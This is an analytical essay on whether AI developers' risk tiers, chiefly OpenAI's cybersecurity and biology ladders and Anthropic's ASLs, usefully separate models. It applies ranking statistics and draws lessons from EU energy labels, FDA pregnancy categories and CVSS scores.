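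In the AI Security Institute's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 on an easier network, so that network could distinguish, at least roughly, between two models within High. On Zero Energy, Sol always failed and the two Astra models always succeeded, so it separates a High model from two Critical ones. It can't show which Astra model is stronger, because both had perfect records, and a model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

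The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the software flaws it includes allow a full exploit under the default settings. If the same limit applies to OpenAI's runs, Sol's 33.7% is about half of the maximum, and a model scoring 60% would be close to it.

### Does a new tier change what the developer does?

A tier system could pass all the earlier tests and still have no effect on how a developer handles its models. The treatment test compares what the developer does when a model changes tier with what it does when the tier stays the same. The analyst should first write down what the framework requires at each tier. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at High, and at Critical also during development, whether or not the company plans a release. So a move to Critical should change how staff train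 and test a model.

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also isolated testing environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. At release, OpenAI initially gave customers less access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities than it gave a small group of testers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

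Some of these changes would probably have happened without the new tier. OpenAI's two-week pause in some frontier training followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. The company had also strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards at every launch since February, while the tier stayed at High. The analyst therefore has to compare the changes at Critical with the usual changes between launches. The development pauses were clearly larger than usual. The rise in refusals is harder to attribute to the new tier, because a better-trained model might refuse more requests in any tier.

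The move into High is a clearer case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's overall safety approach as similar to that of its predecessors, the main difference being that it was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High in cybersecurity. The treatment changed where the tier had changed and stayed much the same elsewhere.

A separate effect of the AI self-improvement rating is harder to find. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in that area and GPT-6.2 Sol did not, but OpenAI described its "strongest safeguards yet" as applying to both. An analyst would have to find measures that covered only Astra before attributing any to the self-improvement rating.

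The treatment test works only if a framework commits the developer to something. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what companies will do or to check whether they have kept their word. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and a developer can't fail the test if its commitment lets it choose whether to act. The frameworks' scores on the study's 65 criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

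### Twenty models are a small sample

Suppose an analyst examines 20 models and finds all of them in one tier. If the true share of models outside that tier is q, the chance of finding none among 20 is (1 − q)²⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 14%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of models, which gives 15%. So the developer might still place about one model in seven in another tier, and the analyst could have missed them by chance.

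This calculation is relevant only if the 20 models represent a larger group, such as the developer's future releases. If they are all the models on sale, and the question is whether the labels help customers now, the share outside the tier is zero and doesn't need to be estimated.

The 15% figure also holds only if the models are independent, and models from one family are not. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between labels within a family. With five families of four models and a correlation of 0.8, the 20 models count as about six independent ones. The true share outside the tier could then be as high as 40%.

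A good ranking is also weaker evidence when the sample is small. If someone assigned a single Critical label at random among ten models, it would land on the strongest one time in ten and produce a perfect gamma. With five Critical labels, a perfect order would happen by luck only once in 252 tries. A tier system that puts most models in the same tier is therefore both less informative and harder to validate, because even a perfect order is little evidence that the labels are accurate.

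### A verdict on OpenAI's cybersecurity ladder

Among public tier systems, OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers are the best candidate for a full test, because two tiers are in use and outsiders have tested models from both. The main system cards from July to November 2026 cover eight models, with three at Critical (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol) and five at High.

Every Critical model is stronger than every High one, according to OpenAI's own evidence. GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI described the two GPT-6.2 models as its most capable yet for cybersecurity. Of the 28 pairs of models, 15 agree with the tier order, none reverse it and 13 are tied. Gamma is 1.0, tau-b is 0.73 and Somers' D is 0.54, where the highest D possible for eight models in three tiers is 0.75. Random labels would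 produce a perfect order only once in 56 tries, but that comparison is weaker because some of the models belong to the same family.

There is much less independent evidence. Zero Energy confirms the order of only two of the 15 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol with each Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol is not one of the two models that have solved the network, but the institute may not have tested it. That model matters most for the boundary because its product line was at High eight weeks before it moved up. No outside assessor is known to have assigned all eight models to tiers without seeing OpenAI's labels, so kappa can't be calculated.

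The ladder passes the treatment test at both thresholds, with some doubt about how much of Astra's treatment was due to the break-in.

It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers still separated models over this period, but only at the threshold for Critical. They did not separate Sol from Luna, despite the gap between their test scores. In July, the cybersecurity tiers would have failed the same test, with a Somers' D of zero. The biology tiers would fail it for the whole period because all eight models are at High.

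### How to pass without improving anything

A developer that knew the procedure could easily raise its score, and the simplest way is to change which models are counted. If OpenAI released eight tiny models that were obviously below High in biology, Somers' D on that ladder would rise from zero to 0.53, even though the original eight models would still share a label. An analyst can catch this by recalculating the figure for the original models alone.

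The developer could also add a threshold wherever it would split the existing models most evenly. If a new line within High in cybersecurity put the two Luna models on one side and the other three High models on the other, D would rise from 0.54 to its maximum of 0.75. The new label would give customers some information, but it would not make the models safer, and the threshold would not correspond to any particular danger. Defining tiers as bands on the Epoch index would be even more effective, because a model's tier would then always be consistent with its score on the index.

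A developer could also easily inflate agreement between assessors by giving them only models far from the threshold, or by supplying all the evidence itself, which could lead them to repeat its mistakes.

The treatment test may be the most harmful one to game. A developer could hold back safeguard improvements and introduce them all when a model reached the next tier. The tier would then appear to have a large effect on treatment, but every model released in the meantime would have had weaker safeguards than the developer could have given it.

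## Whether the loss of resolution matters

A tier system that puts every model in one tier does harm only if somebody would have acted differently on a better label. The argument that the lost resolution matters has four steps:

1. Most current models share a tier.
2. So the label carries little information about any one of them.
3. People make decisions by the label.
4. So those decisions get worse.

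The public record supports steps 1 and 2 for several tier systems. Steps 3 and 4 depend on how people use the labels, which hardly anyone has studied for AI. But other rating systems have become crowded at the top in much the same way, and researchers have measured how some of their users behaved.

### Whether models in one tier need the same safeguards

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, most models share a tier in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models are split between High and Critical, so the argument that the tiers have lost resolution is weaker there.

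A crowded tier may be correct. If eight models all need the same protections, putting them in one tier describes them accurately, and extra tiers would only add unnecessary distinctions.

This defence works only if safeguards that are adequate for the weakest model in the tier are also adequate for the strongest. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon from each of two models, and the same safeguards let 10 of them through. Each success has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack with the weaker model and a 1 in 50 chance with the stronger. The expected number of attacks is then 0.01 for the weaker model and 0.2 for the stronger, which is twenty times as high. To reduce the stronger model's risk to the weaker model's level, the developer would have to let through only one person in 2,000 instead of one in 100.

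A developer can avoid the problem by setting the tier's safeguards for the strongest model in it. The weaker models then have more protection than they need, which costs money and annoys users but doesn't put anyone in danger. However, the strongest model changes with almost every release, so the developer has to keep strengthening the safeguards while the tier's name stays the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic have applied different safeguards to models in the same tier. OpenAI gave Luna fewer safeguards than Sol, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 broader biology protections than Sonnet 5. If those decisions were right, the shared tier correctly described the minimum protection each model needed, but not the additional protection some of them needed.

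Even the minimum security a tier requires is sometimes unclear. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that some people thought the ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it was not meant to cover sophisticated insiders at all. He considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available and thought Anthropic probably met the looser one without some of its more demanding measures. Judging whether ASL-3 security is enough for the most capable model under it requires knowing which standard Anthropic was applying.

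### Whether a trigger needs to rank models

A label that can't distinguish Sol from Luna may still serve its purpose. Of the three uses of a tier, the designers intended it to trigger safeguards, and that doesn't require ranking the models that reach it.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that a coarse trigger can work. Making a model resist jailbreaks took work from many parts of Anthropic, but none of that work required knowing which ASL-3 model was the most dangerous. Engineers had to build filters into production systems and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to decide which customers could have exemptions, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like its policy, because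 the ASL-3 standard gave everyone a stated goal.

But a trigger also has to work more than once. After a developer has moved all its models into one tier, a more capable model triggers nothing new until it reaches the next threshold, which may be much higher. Karnofsky noticed a change of this kind at Anthropic, where the preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the work towards ASL-3 and the goals seemed "daunting and abstract".

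Karnofsky blamed this on goals that were not close to achievable, not on crowding. But the two problems are related, because when thresholds are far apart, many models fall between them and the next set of safeguards is likely to be a large jump from the last. A closer threshold might have given staff an ambitious but achievable goal. Anthropic now tries to do roughly that with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that are not tied to tiers.

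A developer can also improve its safeguards when its models haven't reached a new tier, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity while its models stayed at High. But when models of different capability share a tier, outsiders have less evidence that a developer should have acted if it does nothing.

### Who reads only the label

Anyone who needs to compare models can consult much better sources than the tier. System cards contain test scores, and every three to six months Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain how its models' capabilities, possible threats and safeguards fit together. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in these reports than in a verdict on a threshold, because it can describe the level of risk without automatically triggering a burdensome response. On this view, a better label would help only people who don't read these documents.

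The detailed documents have weaknesses too. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the Risk Reports but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. When they wrote in early 2026, the policy required outside review only for reports that covered a "highly capable" model, which was a very high bar, and that Anthropic considered significantly redacted. A tier also depends on the company's judgement, but it is easier to hold a company to a short public verdict than to a long argument with parts missing.

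It is hard to say who relies on the label alone. Journalists put it in headlines, as they did with Astra's Critical rating. Staff outside the safety teams may know little more about a model than the standard they have to meet. It is less clear whether laws rely on the label. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, but those rules mostly require a company to have a framework and report on it. They don't generally attach a penalty or a duty to the word "High". There seems to be no survey of whether business customers look at tiers when they choose a model, and price and performance probably matter more to most of them.

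Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In February 2026, it concluded that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Karnofsky adds that more than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, a well-resourced randomised trial had not produced compelling evidence of high risk.

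The label failed as a warning because Anthropic could not establish which side of a single threshold its models were on, which left governments little to act on. Adding thresholds on either side of it would not have settled that, so this case counts against the argument about resolution.

Data on appliance shoppers give a better idea of how many people look past a label's main information. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) draws on a survey of 20,073 people who had recently bought products with an energy label. Of these, 62% said they had used the main energy information at the top, and 37% said they had also used the symbols lower down. A public database with more details on about two million models had 6.6 million visits in 2025. Most visitors arrive by scanning a code on the label. The Commission found that the database was not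 yet widely known, even among public procurement buyers, who might be expected to look for such details.

### The EU energy label

The energy label is also the best-studied example of a rating scale whose top class filled up. It began in 1995 with classes from A to G. Appliances improved until about 90% of electrical devices were marked A, according to ZEW's *New Power Efficiency Label Released by the EU Is Little Informative*. Regulators added A+, A++ and A+++ above A. They also tightened the minimum standards. After 2014 manufacturers could no longer sell new fridges below A+ in the EU, so a green A+ label marked the worst class of new fridge on the market.

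The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) restored the A to G scale, and shops began to display the new labels in March 2021. No product was supposed to qualify for A at the start. The Commission must review a label when it estimates that 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B, provided that further technical progress is likely. This review requirement goes further than the EU's rule for AI, which requires an unreached tier but doesn't limit how many models may share the tier below it.

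Economists have tested the labels with choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price, energy class and other features. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how much money each feature is worth to a buyer. The University of St. Gallen's *New EU energy label critical for emissions' targets* (2009) describes an early experiment with televisions. Half of the participants saw classes from A to G, and the other half saw a proposed scale with extra classes above A, called A-20%, A-40% and A-60%.

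With the extra classes, the label's weight in people's decisions fell from 34% to 24%, and the weight of price rose from 35% to 44%. People who saw the old scale would pay €132 more for an efficient television, compared with €28 for those who saw the new one. They thought the step from A-20% to A-40% was much smaller than the step from B to A, although the difference in energy use was similar.

*Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (Heinzle and Wüstenhagen, 2012) found the same tendency for the A+ and A++ classes in 2,244 choices by German consumers. Those choices came from two groups of only 90 and 97 people. Unfamiliarity with the new classes may also explain some of the effect.

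Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, ran a larger experiment in 2018, before the labels changed. They asked 1,099 people in Germany to imagine that their fridge had broken down and to choose a replacement. One group saw the classes A+, A++ and A+++. Another saw the same three efficiency levels labelled G, E and B. People were willing to pay €331 more for the best class than for the worst with the old names, and €564 more with the new ones. The researchers estimated that, at typical market prices, the new names would raise the best class's share of purchases from 37% to 53%. A third group saw both labels together, as shoppers might during a changeover, and valued the best fridges no more than the group with the old label did.

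These experiments show that the design of a label can change what people choose, but they don't isolate crowding. In the fridge experiment, both labels had three classes and separated the same products, so they carried the same information in bits and differed only in their names and colours. In the television experiments, the label with more classes had less influence. If a developer added "High+" and "High++" to relieve a crowded High tier, readers might therefore pay less attention to the differences.

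The choices in the fridge study were also all hypothetical, although the Commission's report describes the study as research on market data.

Sales records are more convincing, and they show smaller effects. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) tracked online sales of fridges and freezers at nine retailers in four countries. After the relabeling, the share of purchases in the two lowest classes, F and G, fell by about 10 percentage points. The other classes did not change significantly. These results were preliminary, and the data did not record which label a shopper saw.

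The same records show roughly how much crowding the new scale removed. The most common class held 53% of the models before the change (A++) and 46% afterwards (F). If classes A to C count as one, the chance that two randomly chosen models were in different classes rose from 60% to 66%. The reform was meant to spread products out, so this modest gain suggests that part of the change in sales came from the less flattering letters. Fridges that had been A++ were now mostly E or F. The researchers were still refining their analysis of this split, which would be the most direct test of what happens when regulators divide a crowded class.

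Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025), in *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, modelled fridge demand using sales data from Belgium, France, Germany and Poland. When they simulated introducing the new labels a month early, with the same products on sale, average energy use fell by between 0.7% in France and 2.2% in Germany. When they instead simulated a ban on classes F and G, with E-class fridges replacing the banned ones, energy use fell by 9.6% to 15.5%, but prices rose by 6.4% to 9.4%.

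People use the label to make decisions, and a better label improves those decisions somewhat. In the simulation, a rule about what companies may sell had a far larger effect than a better label did. If AI is similar, the safeguards a tier requires matter much more than how finely the tiers distinguish between models.

A scale can become crowded again after it is revised. Within six years of the review of the washing machine label, 90% of the models registered in the EU database had reached class A, so two models picked at random had less than a one in five chance of being in different classes. By contrast, televisions and other displays improved more slowly than regulators expected, and a quarter of the models are in G, the lowest class. The energy labels revised in 2019 took four to five years to prepare. AI developers would have to revise their tiers much faster, since OpenAI's flagship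 models went from below High to Critical in cybersecurity in about nine months.

The comparison between fridges and AI models has limits. A laboratory can measure a fridge's electricity use, typically for between €1,000 and €10,000 per fridge model, but nobody can run a comparable test of how much an AI model would help a terrorist. Manufacturers mostly assign energy classes themselves, as AI developers assign tiers, but public authorities can check the energy classes. In one EU project, 43% of 265 appliances tested in laboratories had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance, though the authorities had chosen products that seemed likely to fail. The energy label is also meant to guide buyers, whereas an AI tier mainly binds the developer that assigns it, so a buyer who ignores the tier still gets a model with whatever safeguards the developer has added.

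### The US pregnancy letters

Doctors also faced a crowded category, with more at stake. From 1979, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the letters A, B, C, D and X to describe the risk of taking a prescription drug during pregnancy. About two-thirds of the drugs with a letter were in category C. A doctor choosing between three common antidepressants (sertraline, fluoxetine and citalopram) found all of them in that category.

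Category C was crowded partly because drugs could enter it for two reasons. Some had harmed the fetus in animal studies and lacked good studies in pregnant women, while others had no adequate studies in either animals or women. The category therefore didn't distinguish drugs with evidence of harm from drugs that hadn't been adequately studied. OpenAI's High tier similarly includes some models because of findings and others as a precaution.

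The letters also looked like a ranking but weren't really one. Category X meant that the risks of using a drug in pregnancy clearly outweighed any possible benefit. Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, was in this category. So were oral contraceptives, largely because a pregnant woman has no use for them. A reader who took X as a measure of danger would have overestimated the harm of taking a contraceptive before discovering a pregnancy. Adding categories would not have fixed this error, because the reader misunderstood what the label measured. People make the same mistake if they read one of Anthropic's ASLs, which is a set of safeguards, as a level of capability.

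In June 2015, the FDA began replacing the letters with text. The new labels summarise the known risks, discuss what a doctor should consider and describe the data. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2026, when it stopped defining higher ASLs and put more of its assessment into Risk Reports.

The FDA had good reasons to think that doctors were misreading the letters. It is much less clear that the text that replaced them led to better prescriptions, because it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Adam, Polifka and Friedman reported in 2011 that the risk of birth defects in humans was undetermined for almost 98% of the drugs the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010. Doctors can at least learn from a paragraph that the evidence is missing, which they couldn't learn from the letter C. But a paragraph takes longer to read, and it is still hard to choose between two drugs with equally little evidence.

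For most drugs in pregnancy, the evidence was nearly as poor as it is for AI models and weapons. But researchers can improve the evidence on drugs by keeping registers of women who took them and recording the health of their babies. AI developers hope never to have a comparable record. A doctor also has to choose a treatment for a particular patient, and a label that doesn't distinguish between the options can't help with that choice. Few people outside an AI company make such direct decisions about a model's biological risk.

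### Severity scores for software flaws

Security teams have a clearer need for ranking because they can't fix everything. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 and above are Critical. FIRST, the international association of security teams that maintains the system, has estimated that organisations can fix only 5% to 20% of their known flaws in a month.

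FIRST also maintains a newer score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. To compare the two scores, FIRST looked at about 139,000 flaws known at the start of October 2023. Attackers were seen exploiting about 2.8% of them over the following month.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of chosen flaws exploited | Lift |
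|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% | 1.4 |
| EPSS probability of 10% or higher | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 24 |

A team that followed the CVSS rule would have had to fix more than half of all known flaws, several times what it could manage, and 96% of that work would have gone to flaws with no observed exploitation that month. The crowding alone made a good result impossible, because a label that covers 57.4% of flaws can't have a lift above about 1.7, even if it catches every exploited one. Using EPSS, a team could have caught nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws with about a twentieth of the work.

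Allodi and Massacci had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with an earlier version of CVSS. Using the case-control method from medicine, they compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that attackers had not. Fixing flaws just because they had high scores reduced risk about as much as fixing flaws at random. Fixing flaws with a published demonstration of an exploit reduced risk more, and fixing those with exploits sold on criminal markets reduced it more still.

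People acted on these labels. In 2019, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to fix Critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days and High ones within 30. In 2021, it added a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using, with separate deadlines, and noted that fewer than 4% of all known flaws had ever been exploited.

This is the strongest support for the argument that crowding makes decisions worse, but CVSS was not meant to predict attacks. It measures how severe a flaw would be if exploited, and attackers also care about how widely the software is used and whether there is an easier way in. EPSS did better mainly because it measures something closer to what the teams needed to know. Dividing the CVSS score more finely would have shortened the list without necessarily putting the right flaws on it.

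The comparison between CVSS and AI tiers also fails because catastrophic misuse has no comparable record of outcomes. Attackers exploit thousands of software flaws each month, so researchers can check a score against real exploits and train a better one. An AI developer that replaced its tiers with predicted probabilities would have little way of knowing whether the predictions were accurate. The developer also uses tiers to make decisions about its own model, whereas a security team uses CVSS to make decisions about other companies' software.

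Crowding hurt security teams so much because they had to ration their effort. Some people who deal with AI are in the same position. An official who has time to examine only two of eight models can't use biology labels to choose them if all eight labels are identical. OpenAI also had to ration computing power when it chose which models to monitor more closely during training. A customer who can afford the best model and trusts its safeguards loses little, because they have nothing to ration.

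### Whether more tiers would lead to better decisions

Lost resolution makes decisions worse only if a better label is available. Adding tiers might provide one, but each new threshold creates another group of models close to it. Tests will put some of those models in the wrong tier, and people will dispute where the rest belong.

Suppose models' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and test results typically miss a model's true capability by 5 points. If the tiers are equally wide, a reader who knows only a model's tier can guess that its capability is in the middle of that tier.

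| Thresholds | Models in the wrong tier | Typical error of the reader's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 14.9 points |
| 3 | 12% | 8.4 points |
| 9 | 35% | 5.5 points |

Finer tiers do put more models in the wrong tier. With nine thresholds, more than a third of the labels are wrong. But most of those labels are off by only one narrow tier, so readers can still estimate a model's capability much more accurately than with coarser tiers. Someone comparing models should therefore prefer nine thresholds, though a developer that has to add safeguards at every threshold may reasonably prefer one.

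The arithmetic assumes that the errors are honest. Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, found that washing machine sales were strongly concentrated around the thresholds between energy classes, because buyers responded to the thresholds and manufacturers designed machines to reach the next class. AI developers instead have an incentive to stay below the next tier, since reaching it brings burdens. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the capabilities for the next level, since reaching it would have implied slowing down or pausing, but he does not think the company made an unreasonable call.

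More thresholds would create more occasions for this pressure, but the pressure at each one could be weaker. A developer would have less reason to resist a finding that a model had crossed a threshold if the result were one extra safeguard rather than a possible pause. This would depend on how the developer divided the requirements among the thresholds, since ten thresholds that could each trigger a pause would be worse than one.

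When the uncertainty is wider than the tiers, adding tiers leads to more disputes without giving readers much more information. Anthropic's AI research threshold, a factor of two, was already disputed. With extra thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5, researchers would have had to argue about those too, because METR's estimates fell on both sides of each.

A developer can add detail without adding obligations. The energy label has long shown a fridge's yearly electricity use in kilowatt-hours next to its class, so shoppers can compare two fridges in the same class. A developer could publish a range of test scores beside the tier and leave the safeguards tied to a few thresholds. No committee would need to rule on a model at the edge of a range, because no safeguard would depend on which side it fell. This would help the official with time for only two models, if the scores measured something close to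 the danger. It would do little for people who look only at the tier. Shoppers still responded when the letters on the energy label changed, even though the label also showed kilowatt-hours.
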